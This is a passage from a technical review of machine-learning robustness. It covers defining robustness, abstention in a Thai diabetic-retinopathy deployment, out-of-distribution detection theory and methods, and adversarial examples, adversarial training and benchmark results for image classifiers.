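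Uncertainty estimates describe how far a prediction or a performance figure might be off, weighting each possibility by its probability, whereas a robustness claim treats every condition in its range alike. Suppose the deposit machine is 98% accurate on normal days and 50% accurate under emergency lighting, which is on one day in a thousand. Its expected accuracy is 97.95%, so emergency lighting barely changes the estimate. But if the range includes emergency lighting, the robustness claim is false for any tolerance below 48 points, the size of the drop in accuracy. Freiesleben and Grote consider uncertainty estimates more useful for single predictions, where a doctor can give less weight to a doubtful one. They prefer robustness for judging a whole model, since people often have no basis for assigning probabilities to future conditions.

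### Objections to the definition

A useless model can be perfectly robust. If 60% of the containers are plastic bottles, a classifier that labels every photograph "plastic bottle" stays 60% accurate when the camera changes. It also satisfies the small-change definition, because its output never changes. Freiesleben and Grote reply that analysing robustness makes sense only for a model that already generalises well enough. If a model doesn't, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". The ISO/IEC draft similarly treats robustness as building on existing performance.

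Neither account sets a minimum for ordinary performance, but one can be added. For example, a deposit machine might have to be at least 90% accurate within its application domain and lose no more than 5 percentage points under the listed changes. This rules out the constant classifier if the performance measure is suitable. Where scratches are rare, a detector that calls every part intact would pass on accuracy alone, so its developers should also measure the share of scratches it finds. Tamponi and colleagues recommend choosing the measure according to which errors matter. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters, for instance, may accept more false alerts.

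Another objection is that no model can withstand every change. The deposit machine gets 2% of containers wrong. If customers brought in only containers of that kind, its accuracy would be zero, and the same argument applies to any model that makes mistakes. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider a universal range of changes pointless and let the user choose the range. This rules out robustness "under any circumstances", but it also means that a robustness claim doesn't cover changes that nobody listed. Developers then have a reason to leave out difficult changes, just as they may be tempted to choose a convenient application domain.

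The ISO/IEC draft offers two ways of compiling the list. Developers can break down the intended use, for example into weather, lighting and road conditions for an automated vehicle, or they can start from failures in the field and add kinds of change that nobody had anticipated. The draft also requires tests of combined perturbations, since a model that works in rain and in darkness may fail on a rainy night. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that developers often use artificial distortions as a stand-in for unforeseen shifts. Such distortions make it easy to compare models, but good results on them are only indirect evidence of how a model will perform under an unforeseen shift.

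Freiesleben and Grote accept that their definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which may also seem crude. With a tolerance of 5 points, a model that loses 4.9 counts as robust and one that loses 5.1 does not, though no customer would notice the difference. But their formula also provides a scale, because the smallest tolerance at which a model passes over a fixed range equals its worst loss over that range. Developers can report that number or, better still, the accuracy at each level of change. Suppose the deposit machine is 98% accurate in full light, 95% at half brightness, 88% at a quarter and 70% at a tenth. It is robust to dimming down to half brightness with a tolerance of 5 points, and down to a quarter with a tolerance of 10. A certification body still needs a threshold to make its decision, but a buyer with unusually dark shops can use these figures to see what accuracy to expect.

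### Models that decline to answer

The hardest cases for the definition involve abstention, in which a model declines to answer and passes the case to a person or a safe default. The best-documented example comes from Thailand, where Google tested a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Results could take ten weeks at the time, and the system was meant to return them in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

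Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the MIT Technology Review article reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes.

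The rejections were deliberate. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blurs and dark areas can hide the features a diagnosis depends on, so the system may cautiously call such an image ungradable. During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed these images with the patient's records before anyone made a referral. This avoided some unnecessary trips but also gave work back to the specialists the system was supposed to relieve.

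Informed readers have reached opposite verdicts on whether this counts as robustness. The verdicts are compatible, because one concerns how many images the system can grade and the other concerns how accurate its diagnoses are. Freiesleben and Grote list the Thai clinics among their examples of models that fail in deployment, because the model could not grade many of the images. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, write that the data in a later publication on the Thai screening programme support the system's robustness. That publication, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* by Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), reports a trial at nine clinics in which the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease and retina specialists were 93.5% accurate.

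Accuracy figures alone can hide the difference. In an earlier validation with Thai images, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues calculated accuracy on gradable images only (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). The later trial referred 31.5% of patients, but that total combines patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. Yuan and Lee call the system's supposed advantage in identifying ungradable images "implied but unproven".

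Whether a model meets an accuracy requirement can depend on how rejected inputs are scored. Suppose a model receives 1,000 scans, rejects 200 and gets 760 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy is 95% on the scans it answers, but only 76% if every rejection counts as an error. If specialists then read the rejected scans with 93% accuracy, the clinic as a whole gets 946 right, or 94.6%, but needs 200 specialist readings to do so. If the required accuracy is 90%, the model fails only when rejections count as errors.

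A loss function can make the choice explicit. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection r, which covers the specialist's time and the patient's journey. The total loss is then 40 + 200r. Suppose the model would have got 60 of the 200 rejected scans wrong if forced to answer. The total loss without rejections would then be 100, so rejecting those scans is worthwhile when r is below 0.3, the model's error rate on them. r may be far below 0.3 when a specialist works down the corridor, but it may be above 0.3 when the patient has to lose a day's wages to reach another clinic, in which case the same rejection rule would do more harm than good.

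In their white paper, Schweighofer and colleagues favour abstention for unfamiliar inputs. They want systems to handle situations missing from the training data correctly, ideally through a failsafe mechanism, and their audits examine what happens after the model flags an input. But a model that rejected everything would never give a wrong answer, so a robustness claim for a model that can abstain also needs a target for the share of cases it answers. If a retinopathy system rejected 5% of scans in the laboratory and 20% in the clinics, its coverage would have fallen by 15 percentage points, even if its accuracy on the remaining scans had not dropped. Whether that is tolerable depends on who handles the rejected scans. The thermos flask in the deposit machine involves no such trade-off, because declining to answer is the only correct response.

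## Out-of-distribution inputs

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs arise when a model encounters something that the application domain leaves out, without anyone intending the model to fail, as when a customer puts a steel thermos flask into the deposit machine. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a self-driving car meets an object that its training did not cover, and it should warn the driver and hand over control.

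### Three definitions

Schweighofer and colleagues count an input x as OOD if it belongs to the set

O = {x : p(x) ≤ ε}, with ε ≥ 0,

where p is the reference distribution and ε is a threshold that somebody has to choose. A common choice puts a small share of normal inputs, such as 5%, below the threshold. Some of these will be rare inputs that the application domain includes, like the smeared metal parts.

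A stricter definition, the case ε = 0, counts an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support of p, roughly the set of inputs that p can produce. This definition needs no choice of threshold and never labels a normal input OOD, but it may leave nothing to detect. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images gives every possible image a density above zero.

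Other researchers define OOD inputs by their source. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a theoretical paper from 2022, assume that inputs in use come from a mixture

D = (1 − π) D_in + π D_out.

Here D_in produces normal inputs, D_out produces inputs whose right label is not on the model's list, and π is the unknown share of inputs that come from D_out. An input is OOD if it came from D_out, whatever it looks like. Suppose a customer puts in an aerosol can base-first, and the photograph shows a round metal base that looks just like a drinks can's. The can is OOD because of its source, but its photograph is probable under the reference distribution. The supermarket cares about the source, but no detector could determine it from that photograph.

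The definition by probability suits an audit best because it refers to the written application domain and applies to a single input. In practice, though, detectors learn what is normal from training data, so they measure how unusual an input is compared with that data. This indicates how improbable the input is in the application domain only if the training data represent that domain well.

### New classes and changed appearances

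A thermos flask is a new-class input because none of the model's possible answers is right. A glass bottle wrapped in Christmas paper is a changed-appearance input because it looks unfamiliar, but "glass bottle" is still the right answer. Researchers usually call the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift, although "covariate shift" also means a change in a whole distribution of inputs.

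Whether an out-of-distribution input has a right answer depends on the list of labels. A green part is outside the scratch detector's application domain, but it has a right answer because it is either scratched or intact. The thermos flask would also have one if the deposit machine's manufacturer added the label "not a drinks container".

Abstention is the only correct response to a new-class input. For a changed-appearance input, it is a fallback, useful only when the model would otherwise be wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that training a model to detect new-class inputs can make it less accurate on changed-appearance inputs. They used outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees images from an unrelated collection. The classifier sorted small photographs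 into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of animals and vehicles. Outlier exposure made most kinds of new-class image easier to detect, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on changed-appearance images, such as blurred or foggy images of the same ten classes.

### Why low density is a poor guide

Applying the definition by flagging improbable inputs is difficult for continuous quantities, because p(x) is then a density, a probability per unit of volume, and its value changes with the units.

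Suppose the brightness b of the deposit machine's photographs is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is then 1 everywhere, so no photograph is less normal than another. If the camera records b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), and a dark photograph with b = 0.1 has nine times the density of a bright one with b = 0.9. If it records √b, the density is 2√b, and the dark photograph has only a third of the density of the bright one. The photographs and their frequencies are the same in all three cases, but the bright photograph is the less normal of the two when the camera records b², and the dark one is when it records √b.

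The general rule is that a change of coordinates f divides the density at x by the factor by which f stretches space there:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, even with a perfect density model, developers can give inputs almost any ranking by density if they choose suitable coordinates. They can also make the density constant, so that all inputs rank equally. A perfect classifier doesn't have this problem, because the correct label for a photograph of a bottle is the same however the camera stores it.

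Digital photographs have finitely many possible values, so each has a true probability, and converting the file without loss doesn't change it. But that probability depends on how finely the camera divides brightness. Le Lan and Dinh regard such divisions as another choice that developers have to justify from what they know about the task.

In high dimensions, a detector that flags low-density inputs can also miss inputs in regions where samples practically never fall. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so the distance is close to √1000, or about 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance, so it is highest at the origin, about 10^217 times higher than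 at a typical sample. The detector would therefore rate the origin as the most normal point, although samples practically never fall near it. They fall further out because that region has vastly more volume.

One remedy is to test for typicality, for example by accepting only inputs whose log density is close to the average. This test flags the origin. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one measures. The average of the 1,000 coordinates is normally within about 0.1 of zero, so the origin looks typical by that measure. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at the usual distance of 31.6 from the origin, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations too high.

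Real images show the same pattern. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density, on CIFAR-10. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They measured bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value, so a lower number means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothes assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, which averaged 1.833 bits per dimension, than to clothes, which averaged 2.958.

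Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect in PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, two other kinds of generative model. It did not occur in reverse, and a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. For a simplified version of Glow, they could explain the difference by the lower variance of the house-number images, which places them near the middle of the distribution, where density is highest, like points near the origin of the Gaussian.

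The experiments alone do not show whether better models would solve the problem. If the two kinds of image do not overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and the failure would be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions are so separate, and their proof applies when they overlap.

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. This is the likelihood ratio again, and it requires guessing what OOD inputs look like. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs have mean 0, OOD inputs have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect density model of the in-distribution inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but a developer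 who has never seen an OOD input has no reason to prefer high values to low ones.

A density model can also accurately capture details that are irrelevant to the detection task. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many cats as dogs and the model has learned how common each breed is, it gives any given dog a probability 100 times lower than any given cat. A detector for other animals would work better if it modeled only the species.

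### How detectors work

Developers usually set a detector's threshold so that it flags only a small share, such as 5%, of normal inputs held back from training. Detectors differ mainly in the score they use. For each score below, a higher value means a less familiar input.

**Softmax.** The last layer of a classifier produces a number z_k, or logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

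p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used, is one minus the highest probability the classifier gives any class. If a photograph has logits of 9, 3 and 3 for glass bottle, plastic bottle and can, the classifier gives glass bottle a probability of 99.5%, and the score is 0.005.

**Energy.** Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A photograph with logits of 4, −2 and −2 also gets 99.5% for glass, although the evidence for every class is weaker. The energy score keeps this information:

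E(x) = −log Σ_j e^(z_j).

It is about −9 for the first photograph and −4 for the second, so a threshold of −6 would flag only the second.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This score uses the features, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Developers calculate the mean feature vector μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary around those means. The score for an input with features h(x) is its squared distance from the nearest class:

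M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix gives more weight to differences along features that vary less. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input 4 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 16, while one 4 units away along the second scores 0.64.

**Density.** Developers train a generative model on normal inputs and use −log p(x) as the score. It inherits the problems with density described above.

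**Reconstruction** methods use an encoder to compress the input and a decoder to restore it. Developers train both on normal inputs, expecting them to restore unfamiliar ones badly, and use the difference between the original and the restored version as the score. This fails if the model also restores unfamiliar inputs well. Li and colleagues added noise to close-up photographs of textures and gave them to an image generator trained on ImageNet. The generator often restored the photographs accurately, although it had never trained on them.

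In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to define the OOD scenarios they expect, much as they define the application domain, and to collect test data for each. Developers must set the detection threshold on one set of data and measure detection on another, but the audits don't prescribe a score. For the deposit machine, the scenarios might include kitchenware, toys and tins of food. Good results on these don't guarantee that the detector would reject an object outside the tested scenarios, such as a shoe.

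### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores share a flaw that a better formula cannot repair. Their argument has five premises:

1. An OOD detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution than the normal inputs.
2. A classifier learns whatever helps it to tell its own classes apart, and has no reason to learn anything else.
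3. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same features as a familiar one. Because the logits depend only on the features, they will then match too.
4. Where the features do differ, only a few of them may matter, and which ones these are depends on OOD inputs that the developer has not seen.
5. Doubt about which label is right differs from doubt about where the input came from. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar one.

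They conclude that these detectors test whether the features are unusual or the label is uncertain, which is a different question from the one in the first premise.

Li and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. They then tested it on images of dogs. A classifier can tell cats from trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

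Because three classes are very few, Li and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier as an "oracle" on the features of both normal and OOD images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate new images in the harder collections. With the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, it still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on one of them. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear oracle missed.

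More recent evidence suggests that the features usually contain enough information to detect OOD inputs, but that developers cannot find it without the right examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear detectors to the features of 11 ImageNet classifiers. When they fitted and tested a detector on different images from the same OOD collection, the average AUROC was 0.989. When they fitted it on the other collections and tested it on the one left out, the average fell to 0.917. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple score that uses no OOD images. The fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular collections, which supports the fourth premise more strongly than the third.

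For the fifth premise, Li and colleagues looked at ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Classifiers are unsure about these because more than one label fits, and scores based on the logits separated them from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers also set thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images and measured how many OOD images were missed. Papers on image detectors often call this miss rate FPR@95, because they treat the normal images as the positives. Across 14 models and three OOD collections, the softmax score missed 66.5% of OOD images on average.

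One example is less convincing. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its usual test data, but the scores failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. These pairs have the same three possible answers as the originals, so they are changed-appearance inputs. Flagging them was unnecessary if the model judged them correctly.

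### Possible repairs

Developers might combine feature-based and logit-based scores, on the theory that the two fail in different cases. Li and colleagues found that this helped on textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. Combining scores cannot help when an out-of-distribution input has the same features as an in-distribution one.

Adding an "anything else" class lets a classifier reject inputs that belong to none of its known classes, but how well this works depends on the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

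Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, as do ensembles, which train several models and compare them. More training data reduces this uncertainty without reducing the number of unfamiliar things in the world. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that detection of out-of-distribution inputs got worse as they added training data.

Larger models and more varied training data help most, because a model trained on more kinds of things learns more features. Li and colleagues agree but found that progress was slow on images that resemble the known classes.

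Another reply is that a detector can be useful even if it detects something other than OOD inputs. A photograph with several objects is not OOD, but the classifier may well label the wrong one, and a person might want to check it. A developer who wants to prevent errors can therefore find an alarm useful even if it would count as false in a test of OOD detection. This defends the softmax score as a warning of likely mistakes, which is a weaker claim than that it detects unfamiliar inputs, and the score would still miss a dog that the classifier confidently labels a cat. Li and colleagues show that such failures are possible and that no score based on the same features can rule them out, but how often they happen depends on the classifier and its inputs.

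### What normal inputs alone can teach

Fang and colleagues studied whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from normal examples alone. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk for every combination of normal and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that it is not learnable if all combinations are allowed.

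The main obstacle to detecting out-of-distribution inputs is that some look the same as normal inputs. Suppose a deposit machine photographs each item, and the 10% of normal items and 50% of aerosol cans that go in base first produce indistinguishable photographs, while everything else is easy to tell apart. If a share α of all items are aerosol cans, flagging these photographs causes errors on 0.1(1 − α) of items and accepting them causes errors on 0.5α. Flagging therefore causes fewer errors only when α is above one sixth. A developer who has only photographs of normal items, even a million of them, knows neither α nor the 50% figure, and so cannot tell which rule is better.

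Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could come from both distributions, because an input that lies between the training examples might belong to either. They also found conditions under which detection can be learnable, such as a finite number of possible inputs, or OOD images that differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extended the theory to AUROC, again with both impossibility results and favourable cases. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

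Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of success. An algorithm may eventually succeed on every problem without anyone knowing in advance how many examples it needs, or a fixed number of examples may be enough for all problems. Their results depend on what developers can assume:

| Assumption | Eventual success | Fixed number of examples |
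|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD inputs never overlap | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| A gap of known width separates them | yes | yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | yes | yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | not guaranteed in two or more dimensions | not guaranteed |
| The same, and normal inputs have a density | yes | not guaranteed |

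A simple detector explains the second row. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every normal one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it flags fewer normal inputs as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data there happen to have convenient properties like this gap. But a developer who has only normal examples cannot check whether the gap exists, and, as in the dogs and cats example, it can vanish in the features a classifier has learned.

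### Results from 2026

Benchmarks of images from new classes usually combine ImageNet with photographs from other sources. Those photographs may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as content, so a detector can score well by relying on style. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by searching ImageNet's own validation set for photographs that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They found 655, including one of a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which the original labellers had called an electric ray.

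Researchers tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best combination of detector and classifier missed 64.4% of the new-class images. For the weakest classifier, the best detector missed 80.2%. They also tested models that compare images with written labels, some with extra labels for things outside the 1,000 classes, but every combination missed at least 51%. These images had misled human labellers, so they are probably harder than most new-class inputs a model would receive. With one strong classifier, the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier benchmark.

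A more accurate classifier doesn't reliably make out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but declined once advanced training methods raised accuracy above that of the standard version. The best detector also varied with the training method, so a developer who retrains a classifier should test the detector again.

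Lee and Kang endorse the common practice of tuning a single constant on a designated collection of OOD images. This tuning did not inflate the results on other collections. The misleading gains came from more flexible detectors.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare, as the deposit machine's did. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, t the true-alarm rate and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

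πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to two detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The first catches 95% of OOD inputs, like the deposit machine's detector, and the second catches only 35.6%, like the best classifier-based combination in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Real alarms if the detector catches 95% | Real alarms if it catches 35.6% |
|---|---|---|
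| 1 in 10 | 68% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.7% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is out-of-distribution and the first detector still catches 95% of them, its false-alarm rate would need to be about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real.

The number of alarms is a poor guide to how many inputs are OOD. The first detector flags 5% of inputs when none are OOD and 5.09% when 1 in 1,000 are. An operator would need to check a sample of the alarms by hand to notice the difference.

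The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the fallback. A deposit machine can return the bottle and let the customer try again, so stopping one normal bottle in twenty is only a nuisance. A car that checked ten camera frames a second at the same false-alarm rate would ask the driver to take over about once every two seconds.

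## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input, such as the bottle with the sticker, exists because someone looked for a way to make the model fail. The search usually starts from an ordinary input that the model gets right. The result may look almost the same as the original, but practically nobody would come across it by chance.

### The standard problem

Schweighofer and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

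maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct answer. δ is a list of changes, one for each value, so x + δ is the altered photograph. L is again the loss, the norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Under zero-one loss, the maximum is 1 if any permitted change makes the model wrong and 0 if none does. Attackers usually maximise a smoother loss so they can tell whether a change has brought the model closer to a mistake.

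The usual norms have p = 1, 2 or ∞. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value by 3 and another by 4 and leaves the rest alone. The 1-norm adds up the changes and gives 7. The 2-norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ∞-norm is the largest single change, 4.

For images, researchers often use the ∞-norm with ε = 8/255. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may make every value up to 8 steps brighter or darker, about 3% of the full range. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that ε is kept this small because the change should be hard for people to notice. Even within this limit, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with up to 17 options each, which allows up to about 10^3780 versions, too many to test them all.

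The choice of norm matters as much as the size of ε, because a model can withstand every change permitted under one norm and fail under another. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the ∞-norm limit, gives a 2-norm of about 1.74, far above the common 2-norm limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the 2-norm limit but is 16 times the ∞-norm limit.

The problem fits the definition of robustness as retained performance. The range contains every distribution that an attacker could produce by changing each input within the limit, and the highest risk over that range is

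E[max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y)], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

With zero-one loss, one minus this number is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right whatever the attacker does to them. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the loss of performance is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Averaging over the possible changes would make little sense, because an attacker who has found one that works can use it every time.

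### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can change. An attacker with full access (the white-box setting) has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the input raise the loss fastest. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and observe the answers. A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target, because the attacker builds a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the real one. Schweighofer and colleagues call the frequent success of such attacks perhaps the most surprising fact about adversarial examples.

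A robustness figure is incomplete without a threat model, because the same classifier can look much more robust under one threat model than under another. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 46% accurate against attackers with full access to the model and 64% accurate against transfer attacks.

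The attacker's goal also matters, because making a model give a particular wrong answer is at least as hard as making it give any wrong answer. A customer gains 17 cents if the deposit machine mistakes a glass bottle for a plastic one, but may gain nothing if it mistakes the bottle for a can. The supermarket can make it harder to find a bottle that fools the machine, for instance by blocking the machine after ten rejected bottles in a row. But this offers no protection if an attacker can buy the same machine and experiment at home.

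Robustness to adversarial inputs is a worst-case property relative to a threat model. An attacker's knowledge and patience matter only if some permitted change can fool the model, in which case they determine whether the attacker finds it.

### Upper and lower bounds

Testers can't try every permitted change, so they run the strongest attacks they know and count the inputs on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. A certified evaluation gives a lower bound by counting the inputs for which there is a mathematical proof that no permitted change makes the model wrong.

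Suppose a tester has 10,000 images. Attacks succeed on 2,500, including those the model gets wrong unaltered, and proofs show that no allowed change can make the model misclassify another 4,000. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 75%, because the other 3,500 are unresolved. The tester can narrow this range with stronger attacks or better proofs, but not by repeating the same attacks on more images.

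The upper bound has often been far too high. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack's creators tried it on more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. One common reason is gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though adversarial inputs still exist.

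Talluri describes a recent case in which evaluators overestimated the robustness of classifiers that used diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to clean up each image before classifying it. The evaluators had calculated the gradients incorrectly and sampled the random cleaning step too few times. When other researchers corrected both mistakes, the apparent robustness collapsed.

AutoAttack remains the standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind. It still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Talluri mentions a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended models.

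In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to identify the possible attacks, which generally means choosing a meaningful measure of distance between inputs. Developers must then consider which defences are feasible and test the model with state-of-the-art attacks suited to it. They must also measure how much robustness any defence they have added contributes. This is sensible because a defence that only masks gradients may contribute nothing.

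### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, X + δ, Y)].

θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set of permitted changes, for example all those with an ∞-norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. At each step, the training program takes some examples, searches for the most harmful permitted change to each, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered versions. The labels stay the same. It then repeats the search, because changes that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

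If the loss were small for every permitted change, no permitted attack could succeed. In practice, the search finds a δ with high loss, but not necessarily the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took several images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that a model trained against this search would resist any other attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence is experimental and doesn't rule out rare changes with much higher loss.

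The search adds a lot of computation to training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with a typical ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary step. Their best CIFAR-10 model also needed hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while the original dataset has 60,000.

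### How robust image classifiers are now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model in each category, with the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model for comparison.

| Dataset and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, clean |
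|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ∞-norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ∞-norm 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ∞-norm 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ∞-norm, accuracy under attack has risen from 46% in 2017 to 75%, but an attacker can still lower the best model's accuracy by 18 points. The ImageNet figure compares well with the CIFAR-100 figure partly because the attacker is allowed only half as large a change to each ImageNet input. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere.

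The last column shows how much less accurate the robust models are than the best ordinary models when nobody attacks. Some of the gap arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures (arrangements of the network's layers). When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the ∞-norm and 8.5 on ImageNet.

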